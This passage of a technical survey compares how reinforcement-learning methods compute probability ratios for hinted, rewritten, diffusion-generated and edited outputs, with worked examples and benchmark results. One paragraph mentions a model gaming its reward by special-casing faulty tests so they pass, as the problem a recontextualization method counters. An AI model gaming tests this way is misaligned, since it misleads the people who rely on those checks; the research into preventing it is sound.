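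Some systems use the shortcut even when the true denominator is available. *Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called LTE. After a group fails, LTE lists the wrong answers in the prompt as a hint, asks the model to try again, and adds the correct new answers to the group. The paper derives the same hinted ratio as Off-Context GRPO, but its experiments set the denominator to 1 for simplicity, according to an appendix. Its gains are therefore evidence for this kind of hint combined with LUFFY's weighting. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with LTE averaged 49.0% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 44.0% for GRPO and 41.7% for GRPO with extra attempts but no hints.

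Tang and colleagues ran two of their ablations on a 4-billion-parameter model, which scored 39.6% with the full method. Treating the hinted answers as ordinary ones lowered the score by 1.5 points, and leaving out the reshaping function raised it by 0.6, so the function made little difference here, though it mattered for LUFFY. In a third ablation, they set the whole ratio to 1, and the model learned almost nothing. They conclude that importance sampling is necessary, but replacing the ratio with a constant removes the policy gradient, so the model would fail to learn whether or not the correction was useful.

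### Rewriting a solution in the policy's own words

Xia, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *RePO* that LUFFY is unstable because it forces the policy to learn from text it did not generate. When they used LUFFY to train the same Qwen2.5-Math model on 18,000 hard problems, its score on MATH-500, a standard set of problems, fell from 43.6% to 0, and it also scored 0 on three of the other five benchmarks. In another experiment, which used solutions from several advanced models, LUFFY reduced a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on AIME 2025 from 65.4% to 46.4%.

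Other groups' results make it unlikely that LUFFY typically collapses. When Yan and colleagues used it to train a weaker Llama model on a set with the same kind of hard problems, reward rose steadily, while ordinary reinforcement learning failed. Tang and colleagues found that LUFFY beat GRPO by 8.3 and 3.2 points on two Qwen3 models. The mismatch between the two models' vocabularies, which Xia and colleagues blame for the collapse, is a weak explanation because LUFFY never uses the stronger model's token probabilities, and all supervised training splits someone else's text into the policy's own tokens. The safer conclusion is that LUFFY can fail badly under some settings and that nothing in its objective prevents this.

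RePO instead shows the policy the expert solution and has it rewrite the solution in its own words. If most answers in a group fail, the rewritten solution replaces the worst of them. On the hard problems that ruined the LUFFY run, RePO raised the MATH-500 score to 78.2%.

Rewriting turns borrowed text into hinted text. The probability of the expert's solution is unknown, but the policy sampled the rewritten version itself, so its probability given the rewriting prompt is known. RePO doesn't use that probability but applies the ordinary GRPO ratio, with the bare question in both terms, as if the policy had solved the problem unaided. This biases the update toward rewritten solutions, as in the uncorrected hinted run that collapsed for Agrawal and colleagues. RePO limits the danger by replacing at most one answer per group, and the policy's own phrasing probably keeps most tokens likely under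 the bare question. Neither safeguard makes the training on-policy, although Xia and colleagues describe it that way.

Sometimes this bias is intentional. In *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (2025), Azarbal and colleagues address rewards that accidentally favor bad behavior, such as special-casing faulty tests to pass them. They sample answers under a prompt that discourages the behavior, then train on those answers as if the prompt had permitted it. This teaches the policy to behave well even when its instructions don't ask for it. Using the exact hinted ratio would defeat the method, because it would cancel the influence of the sampling prompt and restore the incentive to exploit the reward.

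### Drafts that someone has revised

Whether a revised answer is recoverable depends on how the revision works. If the model reads a draft and a critique and then writes a complete new answer, the draft and critique are a long hint. The trainer can divide by the probability of the new answer given both, without considering any other draft. The estimate will be noisy, because a reviser that mostly copies gives very low probability to anything unlike the draft.

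This fails if the reviser can change only part of the text. Suppose the drafter writes "A B" with probability 0.3 and "C B" with probability 0.5, and the editor turns C into A with probability 0.4. The policy is the drafter alone, so it writes "A B" with probability 0.3. If each revised text is weighted by its policy probability divided by its probability given its own draft, the weighted share of "A B" is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × (0.3/0.4) = 0.24. The missing 0.06 comes from the remaining drafts, which the editor can't turn into "A B". Dividing instead by the total probability of "A B" over all drafts, 0.5, gives the correct share, 0.5 × (0.3/0.5) = 0.3, but that total is infeasible to compute for real text.

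Inpainting has the same defect. Masked diffusion models can fill blanks around fixed text, so a trainer can place pieces of a reference solution in the answer and let the model complete the rest. Inpainting-Guided Policy Optimization, a 2025 method, does this when every answer in a group has failed. The trainer can compute the probabilities of the model's choices around those pieces along the recorded path. But the sampler can't produce an answer that lacks the pieces, so reweighting its output can't represent everything the policy might write.

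Supervised training is the older way to use such text, and it needs no denominator. It minimizes

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],$$

where $\mu$ is the whole procedure that produced the revised answers. The average runs over the procedure's own output, so samples are enough and nobody has to know their probabilities. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai and colleagues, 2022) used it in this way. A model answered harmful requests, criticized its answers in light of a written principle, and revised them, often several times. Anthropic then trained a model to give the final revision directly in response to the original request. Reinforcement learning came afterwards, on fresh answers from the trained model.

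Supervised training is simpler because it has a different goal. It makes the policy resemble the procedure, including habits that have nothing to do with the reward, whereas a policy gradient improves the policy's own answers. Supervised training can harm the policy if the text is far from what the policy would write. When Xia and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on financial reasoning written by DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, supervised training reduced its score on AIME 2024 from 75.1% to 41.7%. With RePO's rewritten solutions, the score fell only to 69.2%, and the model also learned more about finance.

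## The case for scoring every step or fixing the order of generation

Text written by someone else comes without a sampling probability, but when a diffusion or editing model generates its own rollouts, the training system can record each random choice the sampler makes. Several methods use this record to compute an exact probability ratio for what the sampler drew. Some score the path, or sequence of choices, one step at a time, and others restrict the sampler so that only one path leads to each output.

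### Each step as an action

PPO's original test tasks had a similar form. A simulated robot makes one movement after another, and the policy gives each movement a probability. For a generator, the state is the unfinished output, the action is the next change to it, and the reward comes at the end. With $s_t$ for the unfinished output before step $t$, the policy gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[A\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,x)\Big].$$

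The system stores the states, recomputes each step's probability under the current weights, and clips each step's ratio separately. The gradient is valid even though the probability of the finished output is unknown, because the path gradients average to the output's gradient. Using separate ratios also avoids multiplying hundreds of factors together, but it introduces the same approximation that GRPO makes with its token ratios.

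DDPO (Denoising Diffusion Policy Optimization), a 2023 method, scores every step of image diffusion models whose samplers add fresh Gaussian noise at each step. Many newer image models use flow matching, and their usual sampler starts from random noise but adds none afterward. Flow-GRPO, a 2025 method, adds noise during sampling so that each step can be scored.

In flow matching, an image $x_0$ and pure noise $\epsilon$ are the two ends of a line, $x_t=(1-t)x_0+t\epsilon$, and the network learns the average direction $v_\theta(x_t,t)$ from image to noise. The noiseless sampler starts at $t=1$ and repeatedly takes a small step backwards, $x_{t-h}=x_t-h\,v_\theta$. Flow-GRPO replaces this with

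$$x_{t-h}=m_\theta(x_t,t)+\sigma_t\sqrt{h}\,z,\qquad m_\theta=x_t-h\Big[v_\theta+\frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big(x_t+(1-t)v_\theta\big)\Big],$$

where $z$ is standard Gaussian noise and $\sigma_t$ sets its strength. The expression $x_t+(1-t)v_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the noise already in the picture. The extra term removes a little more of that noise to make room for the fresh noise. With small steps and an accurate network, the noisy sampler therefore has the same distribution of pictures as the noiseless one at every $t$.

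Each step is now a draw from a Gaussian with mean $m_\theta$ and variance $\sigma_t^2h$, so its ratio is

$$\rho_t=\exp\!\left(\frac{\lVert x_{t-h}-m_{\text{old}}\rVert^2-\lVert x_{t-h}-m_\theta\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2h}\right).$$

Suppose a step moves a pixel from 1.00 to 0.90 under the old weights and to 0.91 under the new ones. Without noise, the recorded value of 0.90 has probability zero under the new weights. If the step adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 and the sampler draws 0.95, the ratio of the new probability density to the old is $\exp\big((0.05^2-0.04^2)/0.02\big)\approx1.05$.

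A whole image is harder to handle because it contains many such numbers. Stable Diffusion 3.5, the model in Flow-GRPO's main experiments, represents a 512-by-512-pixel picture with about 65,000 numbers. If an update shifted the mean of each by 0.01, the logarithm of the ratio would average about −330, so the ratio would be practically zero even though the pictures would look the same. The public code for DDPO and Flow-GRPO averages the log-probabilities of these numbers instead of adding them. Like GSPO's root, this keeps the ratio close enough to 1 for clipping, but the result is no longer the exact importance weight. On fresh samples, averaging changes only the size of the gradient.

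Storing the path takes little memory. At 16 bits per number, one state takes about 130 kilobytes, so a path of ten steps takes 1.4 megabytes and a group of 24 images takes about 35 megabytes. The main burden is training time, because every step needs its own forward and backward pass. Peak memory doesn't have to grow with the length of the path, since the stored states are fixed and the trainer can add up the gradients one step at a time.

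Flow-GRPO saves time by generating its training images in 10 steps instead of the 40 the model uses after training. It raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 59% to 92% on rendering text and from 63% to 95% on GenEval, which tests whether a picture contains the right objects in the right numbers, colors and places.

### Scoring a token where the model wrote it

TraceRL, another 2025 method, applies the idea to text diffusion. It records which tokens the sampler wrote at each step and scores them given the partly filled text that the network received as input then. It trains a second network to estimate future reward from unfinished text and merges neighboring steps to save computation.

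Wang, Turok and colleagues (2026), in *d2*, derive a GRPO objective from the same record. If the sampler fills position $i_t$ at step $t$, the token's ratio is

$$\rho_t=\frac{q_\theta(y_{i_t}\mid s_t)}{q_{\text{old}}(y_{i_t}\mid s_t)}.$$

A record of the order in which the sampler wrote the tokens identifies which of a token's possible probabilities applies. In the two-token text "A B", B has probability 0.2 if the sampler wrote it first and 0.5 if the sampler wrote it after A.

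A standard diffusion model needs a separate pass to score each step, but models that finish one block of text before starting the next need fewer passes. *DiRL* (Zhu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) uses such a model. Each block depends only on the finished blocks before it, so a single pass over a suitably arranged copy of the answer can score one step from every block. For a 256-token answer with 64 blocks of four steps each, four passes are enough.

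Zhu and colleagues call their algorithm the first unbiased version of GRPO for diffusion language models. But the probability ratio in their final objective has the current policy's probability, treated as a constant, as its denominator, so every ratio equals 1 and clipping has no effect. Their 8-billion-parameter model averaged 54.0% on five mathematics benchmarks, against 46.5% for a model of the same size from TraceRL's developers. Zhu and colleagues first fine-tuned their model on solutions from a stronger model, GLM-4.6, so the difference is little evidence about the update rule.

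### The order is also a choice

The ratio in d2 includes the token probabilities but omits $c_\theta(i_t\mid s_t)$, the probability of choosing each position, which is also part of the path's probability.

Kunde, Doudi and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion LLMs with Entropy-Guided Step Selection and Stepwise Advantages*, also leave out the positions because samplers usually pick those where the network is most confident, and that choice can't be differentiated. They add that making a good token more likely also makes the network more confident at its position, so the sampler will tend to fill that position early again.

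Whether leaving out the probability of the position choices matters depends on the sampler. If a fixed rule picks positions from the network's predictions, the recorded choice had probability 1, and small changes in the weights nearly always leave it at 1. The token probabilities then give the whole gradient, except where a small change in the weights changes the order. If positions are chosen at random, as in LLaDA's released code, the token probabilities give only part of the gradient.

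*Mask-Aware Policy Gradients for Diffusion Language Models* (Raajesh, Shah and colleagues, 2026) proves this with a two-token text. Suppose the reward is 1 if the left token is A and 0 otherwise. The network writes A on the left with probability 0.9 if it fills that position first, and 0.5 if it fills it second. The sampler picks the first position at random, favoring the one where the network is more confident.

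With confidences of 0.9 on the left and 0.8 on the right, and a temperature of 0.5, the sampler starts on the right 45% of the time. The average reward is 0.55 × 0.9 + 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.72. If the confidence on the right fell to 0.5, the sampler would start there only 31% of the time, and the reward would rise to 0.78. Training on token scores alone can't produce this improvement, because the right-hand token never affects the reward and so the gradient for its probability averages to zero. The coupling that Kunde and colleagues rely on doesn't help either, because it works through that same gradient.

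Raajesh and colleagues make the order differentiable by drawing positions from a softmax,

$$c_\theta(i\mid s_t)=\frac{\exp(v_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j\ \text{blank}}\exp(v_j/\tau)},$$

where $v_i$ measures the network's confidence at position $i$. If the sampler fills two positions in one step, it draws the second from the remaining blanks. The scores come from the same network outputs as the token probabilities, so the order costs no extra passes. The method computes one ratio for the tokens and one for the positions, and it clips them separately.

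They compared this with their own implementation of d2's token-only method, using LLaDA with 8 billion parameters. Scoring positions improved accuracy by 2.2 to 4.3 points in all 12 combinations of four benchmarks and three answer lengths. At 256 tokens, it raised accuracy from 83.3% to 85.9% on GSM8K and from 39.9% to 43.1% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Their method's final GSM8K accuracy varied by at most 0.2 points across three seeds. The advantage on GSM8K grew from 2.6 to 4.4 points when the sampler could choose among all positions during evaluation instead of the 32 in a block, as one would expect if the order is the cause.

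Su and colleagues, by contrast, found that adding the probability of the order made training collapse early, while training with token scores alone stayed stable. They trained on code, scored a single recorded path, and deliberately used only two prompts per update. They also kept LLaDA's own sampler, where the order depends on which candidate tokens the network happens to draw, and the probability of that order can be much less smooth than a softmax. The two findings are compatible because the order term removes a bias but adds noise, so its value depends on how much of that noise the batch can average away.

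LLaDOU, a 2025 method, scores positions with an additional trained module. When Raajesh and colleagues ran it with every step scored, it reached 84.3% on GSM8K at 256 tokens and took about 800 GPU-hours. Their own method reached 85.9% in about 160 GPU-hours. LLaDOU's published score is higher, at 88.1%, so the comparison is better evidence about compute than about accuracy.

### Recording edits

Scoring paths suits editing models, at least in principle. Summing over all histories is infeasible when a sampler can overwrite tokens or return to an earlier text, but each rollout has one history of finite length. If the drafter writes "C B" with probability 0.5 and the editor turns C into A with probability 0.4, the recorded path has probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. With path scoring, a good grade for "A B" also makes the draft "C B" more likely.

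In March 2026, Kunde and colleagues left revisable tokens to future work, on the grounds that both the actions and the gradient would need a new treatment. A factorization published that November by Zheng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Diffusion Language Models Reconsider Their Commitments?*, supplies the missing probabilities. At each step, their model chooses a set $E$ of existing tokens to edit, a set $U$ of blanks to fill, and a token for every chosen position. The probability of the step is

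$$p(s',E,U\mid s)=\pi_E(E\mid s)\;\pi_U(U\mid s)\prod_{i\in E\cup U}q_\theta(s'_i\mid s),$$

where $s$ is the text before the step and $s'$ the text after it.

The record must include the sets, because they can't be recovered from the text alone. If the model selects an A for editing and draws A again, the text is the same as if the model had left that A alone. The two events have different probabilities, and only the first involves a draw from the token distribution.

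Suppose the model picks its edit with probability 0.3 and its blank with probability 0.5, then draws the two tokens with probabilities 0.4 and 0.8. The step has probability 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.048. If an update raises only the edit's probability, to 0.36, the ratio of the step's new probability to its old one is 1.2. A trainer that scored only the tokens would compute a ratio of 1.0 and miss the change.

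Zheng and colleagues use the factorization for supervised training, not for reinforcement learning. They insert errors into correct text and train the model to find and correct them. To generate text, the model takes the highest-scoring positions for both sets, so $\pi_E$ and $\pi_U$ no longer describe random choices. A reinforcement-learning system would have to draw the sets at random, as Raajesh and colleagues do for filling. LLaDA2.1 would likewise have to replace its thresholds with random draws.

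The timing of edits seems worth learning from reward. In experiments by Zheng and colleagues, delaying revision improved accuracy and more than halved the number of tokens that changed. Nobody has yet shown that a policy gradient over recorded edits can learn when to revise in this way by itself.

### Giving hidden reasoning a density

A model that reasons by feeding mixtures of tokens back into its network needs noise for its rollouts to differ. SofT-GRPO, a 2025 method, adds noise in a form close to ordinary sampling.

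If the network gives token $i$ probability $p_i$, the method adds a random number from the Gumbel distribution to each log-probability, $g_i=\log p_i+\varepsilon_i$. It then applies a softmax to these noisy scores to get the mixture weights. With Gumbel noise, the token with the highest $g_i$ is an exact random draw from the original probabilities. At a very low softmax temperature, the mixture becomes that single token and the method reduces to ordinary sampling.

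Each $g_i$ has a known density, so the log-ratio for one step of reasoning is

$$\log\rho=\sum_i\left[\log\frac{p_i^{\theta}}{p_i^{\text{old}}}-e^{-g_i}\big(p_i^{\theta}-p_i^{\text{old}}\big)\right].$$

The system stores the noisy scores and recomputes $p_i^\theta$ under the new weights. Since it also has the mixtures that it fed into the network, one pass can score all the reasoning steps, as in ordinary text. The noisy scores contain slightly more information than the mixture, because adding the same constant to all of them leaves the mixture unchanged. The ratio is therefore another path ratio, with some extra noise but no bias.

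Storage can become a problem only in this case. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and 4,000 reasoning steps, each rollout has 600 million scores, which take up 1.2 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Limiting the mixture to a few likely tokens avoids this problem, but the trainer then has to record which tokens they were, as with top-k sampling.

On models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, SofT-GRPO beat ordinary GRPO by an average of only 0.13 points with one attempt per problem. With 32 attempts, it led by 2.19 points, so its main benefit was variety among its attempts.

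Latent-GRPO, a 2026 method for reasoning in continuous vectors, reports that applying GRPO to them directly is unstable. One likely cause is that a vector can have a density under the policy without being meaningful. When two correct rollouts use different tokens at the same step, an ordinary language model can raise the probability of both. A Gaussian policy over vectors has a single center, so even with an exact probability ratio, rewarding two different vectors pulls it toward a point between them, which may correspond to neither line of reasoning.

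### What to do about long paths

Each additional step takes more computation and adds randomness that the reward does not measure. Scoring every step is often too slow for language models. Text diffusion commonly takes between 100 and 1,000 steps, and Kunde and colleagues point out that DDPO could run image models at every step because they are far smaller than language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

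For standard models, D2 uses StepMerge, which divides the path into a few segments and scores all the tokens in a segment from the text at its start. This can give the wrong probability for a sample such as "A B". If the sampler fills in A and then B, the token probabilities are 0.6 and 0.5, so the exact probability of the path is 0.30. Merging the two steps scores both tokens with the blanks still in place, which gives 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. If an update only raises the probability of B after A from 0.5 to 0.6, the exact ratio of new to old probability is 1.2, but the merged ratio stays at 1.0.

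More segments reduce the error. Wang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error that falls as the number of segments grows, but the bound is loose and stays well above zero even when every step has its own segment and the error is zero. Their measurements are more useful. On Sudoku, 16 segments led to about the same accuracy as 32 or 64 with much less computation, while training with very few segments was unreliable. On GSM8K, the method raised the accuracy of Dream, another diffusion model, from 71% to 80%, compared with 73% for a method that scores the whole answer as one segment.

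Kunde and colleagues score individual steps exactly, but only the eight at which the network is least certain. They choose these steps because an upper bound on a step's gradient is proportional to the network's uncertainty there. To test the choice, they computed the gradients of all 128 steps for a frozen model and compared their sum with the sum over eight steps. On GSM8K, the eight most uncertain steps gave a cosine similarity of 0.72 with the full gradient, against 0.25 for evenly spaced steps and 0.24 for random ones. With the same computing time, training on eight steps also worked better than training on four or sixteen.

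Training on only the most uncertain steps biases the estimate, because the trainer never uses the others. Randomly chosen steps, scaled up to make up for the missing ones, would give an unbiased estimate. The measured similarities suggest that the bias is worth accepting.

Another solution is to change the model so that one pass can score the whole path. In d2's any-order method, the trainer places a second row of blanks after the finished text and restricts the network's attention so that each blank can attend only to the tokens the sampler had written before filling that position. The score is exact if the model also generated the text under those restrictions.

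Standard LLaDA doesn't work that way, and when Wang and colleagues applied the calculation to its GSM8K answers, they got an average log-probability per token of −3.05 instead of the true −0.13. This put the typical token's probability at about 5% when it was actually 88%. On a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that two of the same researchers had retrained for any-order generation, exact scoring raised GSM8K accuracy from 62% to 67%, compared with 63% for the single-segment estimate.

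Su and colleagues' method, FEROM, addresses the randomness of the order itself. It works out which orders probably led to the finished answer, so it doesn't have to follow the recorded path. For each blank in a partly filled state, it multiplies the probability of drawing the finished answer's token there by the probability of filling that blank next, then normalizes over the blanks.

For "A B" with a coin flip for the order, this gives 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 for starting on the left and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for starting on the right, or 75% and 25%. The correct shares are 62.5% and 37.5%. They differ because the calculation covers only the next step, which leaves out that A becomes more likely once B is in place.

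FEROM saves passes by scoring several tokens from one state, as StepMerge does. When another order of generation has enough probability and computation allows, it follows both orders and weights them by their estimated shares. The weighted sum of token log-probabilities then replaces the answer's log-probability in a clipped ratio for the whole answer. FEROM leaves out the gradient of the order because of the collapse that Su and colleagues saw. It therefore accepts an approximation to the output's ratio, rather than the exact ratio of a recorded path, in return for less noise.

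At 256 tokens, FEROM scored 85.7% on GSM8K, 43.9% on MATH-500 and 46.3% on HumanEval. On MBPP, another set of programming problems, it scored 44.0%, below the best competing method's 50.6%. In low-budget training on code, following several generation orders earned more reward than following one.

### Training from left to right

Ni and colleagues avoid the whole problem by training the diffusion model as if it were autoregressive. In their method, JustGRPO, the sampler always fills the leftmost blank. To score token $k$, the trainer shows the network the first $k-1$ tokens followed by blanks:

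$$\pi_\theta^{\text{LR}}(y\mid x)=\prod_{k=1}^{|y|}q_\theta\big(y_k\mid x,\,y_{<k},\,\text{blanks}\big).$$

Only one order is possible, so this product is the exact probability of the answer. GRPO then works without changes, and the network keeps its architecture.

Ni and colleagues also argue that being free to generate tokens in any order hurts exploration. They compared three ways of filling blanks in the untrained LLaDA model and counted a problem as solved if any of a given number of attempts was correct.

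| Order of filling | GSM8K, 1 attempt | GSM8K, 128 attempts | HumanEval, 1 attempt | HumanEval, 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most confident first | 78.6% | 97.0% | 40.5% | 67.1% |
| Random | 43.3% | 97.5% | 12.4% | 64.9% |
| Left to right | 78.0% | 99.0% | 34.5% | 83.0% |

Filling the most confident blank first matches or beats left-to-right generation when the model gets one attempt per problem, but left-to-right generation solves more problems when it gets many. Reinforcement learning can build only on successes that appear in the rollouts, so the result with many attempts matters more for training. Ni and colleagues attribute the difference to words such as "Therefore" and "Since", which often determine the next step of an argument. A confidence-based sampler tends to skip these words and write easier text first. By the time it fills them in, the text that follows already determines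 which word fits.

With answers of 256 tokens, JustGRPO reached 89.1% on GSM8K, 45.1% on MATH-500, 49.4% on HumanEval and 52.4% on MBPP. Ni and colleagues also reran three methods that estimate the probability of the output, under matched settings. The best of these scored 86.9% on GSM8K and 41.8% on MATH-500. LLaDOU, with its additional module, has a published score of 59.1% on HumanEval, higher than JustGRPO's.

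Exact scoring is not enough by itself, because the order of generation also has to produce good rollouts. In one ablation, Ni and colleagues drew a single random order, kept it fixed throughout training, and left everything else the same. The probability was still exact, but the model reached only 82.2% on GSM8K, compared with 78.6% before training. Random orders often produce broken rollouts because the network must write a token before the text around it exists.

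The experiments are also weaker evidence for the ratio than they look. JustGRPO made one update per batch, so the ratio was always 1 and clipping never acted. The runs do support using an exact gradient of the log-probability, which fresh samples can't replace.

Exact scoring takes one pass per token because the network normally processes the whole text, so the trainer has to hide a different part of it each time. JustGRPO still matched the best accuracy of ESPO, an estimation method, in about the same time and then kept improving. A faster version computes ratios only at the 25% of positions where the network's predictions are least certain, and it reached comparable accuracy sooner. Su and colleagues report that FEROM, when it also updates all the model's weights, comes close to JustGRPO on mathematics and HumanEval with half as many scoring passes.

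A less drastic restriction is to fix the rule for choosing positions and let the order vary with the text. DUEL, the replay method of Turok and colleagues, gives the exact probability in that case, but it would be awkward to use in a ratio. To find the new policy's probability after each update, the trainer would have to replay the rule step by step under the new weights, because each prediction determines the next position. With a recorded path, the trainer already has every state, so it can score the steps in any order or all at once.

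### Training in one order and using another

Left-to-right training improves the left-to-right policy, but people usually choose a diffusion model because it can write several tokens at once. The objective doesn't guarantee that the improvement carries over to other ways of sampling. In "A B", for example, training might raise the probability of B after A without changing the probability of writing B first or of then writing A, so a sampler that started on the right would not improve.

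In practice, the gains carry over to other orders, presumably because all orders share the same weights. The JustGRPO scores above come from LLaDA's usual evaluation, which fills the most confident positions first within blocks of 32 tokens, so the model was already generating in an order it had not trained in. When Ni and colleagues let it write several tokens per step, its lead over the original model on MBPP grew from 10.6 points at one token per step to 25.5 at about five. Its scores on four tests of general knowledge and common sense stayed within about one point of the original's.

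The evidence for fixing the order comes from mathematics and code, where text has a natural direction. Ni and colleagues didn't train on Sudoku or similar logic puzzles, where earlier work found that a free order helps because the easiest square to fill can be anywhere. Scoring recorded steps works well on such puzzles, and Kunde and colleagues used it to reach 94.3% on small Sudoku puzzles with LLaDA.

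Fixing the order also has no direct equivalent for editing. A model that writes each position once, from left to right, produces rollouts with no edits to reward. Training the model to edit requires rollouts that contain edits, and an exact ratio for those rollouts has to be computed from the recorded path.

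## The case for estimating the probability of the finished output

A recorded path contains choices that the reward does not depend on, and these add noise to the path's probability ratio. The alternative is to approximate the probability of the finished text and use that in the ordinary clipped ratio. A good approximation would avoid that noise and let the model learn more from the same rollouts.

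Estimating the probability of the finished output could also take much less compute and memory. A few passes of the network might replace hundreds, the trainer wouldn't have to store intermediate states, and the sampler could fill positions in any order and several at a time. All of this depends on how good the approximation is, and early approximations were crude.

### Scoring every token from a blank answer

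Zhao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *d1*, use the simplest estimate. Their algorithm blanks out the whole answer, runs the network once, and looks up the probability of each finished token at its position. It then treats the tokens as independent:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\approx\prod_{i=1}^{N}q_\theta(y_i\mid x,\,\text{all blank}).$$

In the two-token example, the estimate for "A B" is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, half the true probability of 0.24.

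The factor-of-two error matters because it doesn't cancel in the ratio. When an update raises the probability of B after A from 0.5 to 0.6, the true ratio is 1.125. Like StepMerge's merged steps, the one-pass estimate doesn't depend on this probability, so its ratio stays at 1.0. Its gradient with respect to the probability is also zero, so fresh samples don't help.

*Enhancing Reasoning for Diffusion LLMs via Distribution Matching Policy Optimization* (2025) traces the imprecision to correlations between positions, which a product of independent probabilities leaves out. Suppose "A B" and "C D" are correct answers while "A D" and "C B" are wrong. Rewarding the correct answers raises the probabilities of A and C in the first position and of B and D in the second, so the product rises just as much for the wrong pairs. The network can learn which tokens belong together only from predictions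 made with one of them already in place. Training changes those predictions because they share weights with the predictions made from a blank answer, but the objective does not include them.

The algorithm also blanks out a random part of the prompt, with a new pattern for each update. Both policies in the ratio get the same pattern. Zhao and colleagues treat this masking as a form of data augmentation, and it let them make 12 or even 24 updates per batch of rollouts without losing performance. That saves a lot of time, because generation is slow. But it makes the probability estimate even less accurate, since the network has to predict the answer from a prompt with missing words.

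LLaDA was trained separately for each task. With answers of 256 tokens, accuracy rose from 76.7% to 79.8% on GSM8K, from 32.4% to 37.2% on MATH-500, from 19.5% to 31.3% on Countdown, and from 6.7% to 12.9% on small Sudoku puzzles. These results come from the best of several checkpoints, so they are slightly inflated. The ablations vary only the prompt masking and don't test a better estimate of the probability, so they can't measure how much the crude estimate reduces accuracy.

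LLaDA's developers already had a better way to estimate the log-probability of a text, which was to average over 128 randomly masked copies of it. Zhao and colleagues rejected this method for reinforcement learning because the gradient would have to pass through all 128 copies.

### Keeping part of the answer visible

Two well-chosen masked copies of an answer may be enough to estimate its probability. *DiffuCoder* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter diffusion model to write code and then applied a method called coupled-GRPO. The method masks a random set of tokens in one copy of the finished answer and the remaining tokens in the other, so the network predicts every token once with some of the answer visible. It then averages the resulting score with the score from a fully blank answer. In "A B", the copy that keeps A and blanks B captures the rise in B's probability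 from 0.5 to 0.6.

Training on 21,000 samples raised the average score on EvalPlus, which combines stricter versions of HumanEval and MBPP, from 63.6% to 67.9%. With two independent masks the score was 64.6%, and with only the fully blank answer it was 62.1%, below the starting point. The comparison with independent masks is more informative because it uses the same number of passes. Independent masks can leave a token visible in both copies, so neither copy scores it. The benchmarks are small (HumanEval has only 164 problems), and each score is the best of three sampling temperatures, so the exact margins deserve little weight.

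In *Sketch Then Paint*, Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026) object to random masks because a masked copy can contain tokens that the sampler hadn't yet written when it chose the token being scored. If the sampler wrote A first, it drew A with probability 0.6, but a copy that already contains B gives A a probability of 0.9. For image generation, they went back to scoring from a fully blank state. Their method raised the GenEval score of MMaDA, a diffusion model for text and images, from 0.56 to 0.83, compared with 0.80 for MaskGRPO, which uses random masks. They also trained in stages from layout to detail and gave more credit to tokens written early, so the higher score is only weak evidence that their estimator is better.

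The objection is correct if the goal is to estimate the probability of the recorded path. But the probability of the finished text should include the 0.9, because the sampler could have written B first. The objection still partly applies to the finished text, because a confidence-based sampler may almost never use some of the orders that random masks imply.

### A lower bound from random masks

The evidence lower bound (ELBO) turns scores from random masks into an estimate with a known relation to the true probability. Suppose the sampler fills $N$ positions one at a time in a random order $z$. The probability of the text is then the average, over orders, of its probability along each order. The logarithm of an average is never below the average of the logarithms, so

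$$\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\log\mathbb{E}_z\big[P_\theta(y\mid x,z)\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_z\big[\log P_\theta(y\mid x,z)\big]=\mathcal{L}_\theta(y).$$

The right-hand side, $\mathcal{L}_\theta(y)$, is the ELBO. It is easy to estimate because the logarithm turns the product over steps into a sum. When $n$ blanks remain in a random order, every set of $n$ positions is equally likely to be blank, and each blank is equally likely to come next. The expected log-probability of that step is therefore an average over the blanks. Adding up the steps gives

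$$\mathcal{L}_\theta(y)=\mathbb{E}_{n,s}\left[\frac{N}{n}\sum_{i\ \text{blank in}\ s}\log q_\theta(y_i\mid x,s)\right],$$

where $n$ is a random number from 1 to $N$ and $s$ is the finished answer with $n$ random positions blanked out. One masked copy gives an unbiased estimate of the bound. Models such as LLaDA maximize the same quantity in their original training.

For "A B", the bound is the average of log 0.30 and log 0.18, which is the log of their geometric mean, 0.232. The true probability is their ordinary mean, 0.24. The table shows how each estimate reflects the update that raises the probability of B after A from 0.5 to 0.6.

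| Estimate for "A B" | Before | After | Ratio | Derivative of the logarithm with respect to the 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probability | 0.240 | 0.270 | 1.125 | 1.25 |
| ELBO | 0.232 | 0.255 | 1.095 | 1.0 |
| All tokens from a blank answer | 0.120 | 0.120 | 1.0 | 0 |

The ELBO is close but not exact, because it gives the two orders equal weight, whereas 62.5% of the rollouts that produced "A B" went left first. The bound is exact only if every order gives the text the same probability, as in a perfectly trained network. It also assumes a sampler that fills blanks in random order, but LLaDA usually starts with the blanks it predicts most confidently.

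Ou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*, argue that GRPO's token ratios are the wrong place for this bound. Earlier methods had split the ELBO into one term per token and used each term as if it were the token's log-probability. The inequality holds only for the sum, and a single term isn't the probability of anything the sampler did. Their method, ESPO, treats the whole answer as one action and forms one ratio:

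$$\rho=\exp\left(\frac{\mathcal{L}_\theta(y)-\mathcal{L}_{\text{old}}(y)}{N}\right).$$

Dividing by $N$, like taking the root in GSPO, means that the ratio is no longer the exact importance weight. Ou and colleagues found the method unusable without the division, because differences in the bound grow with the length of the answer, and exponentiating them produces enormous or tiny ratios.

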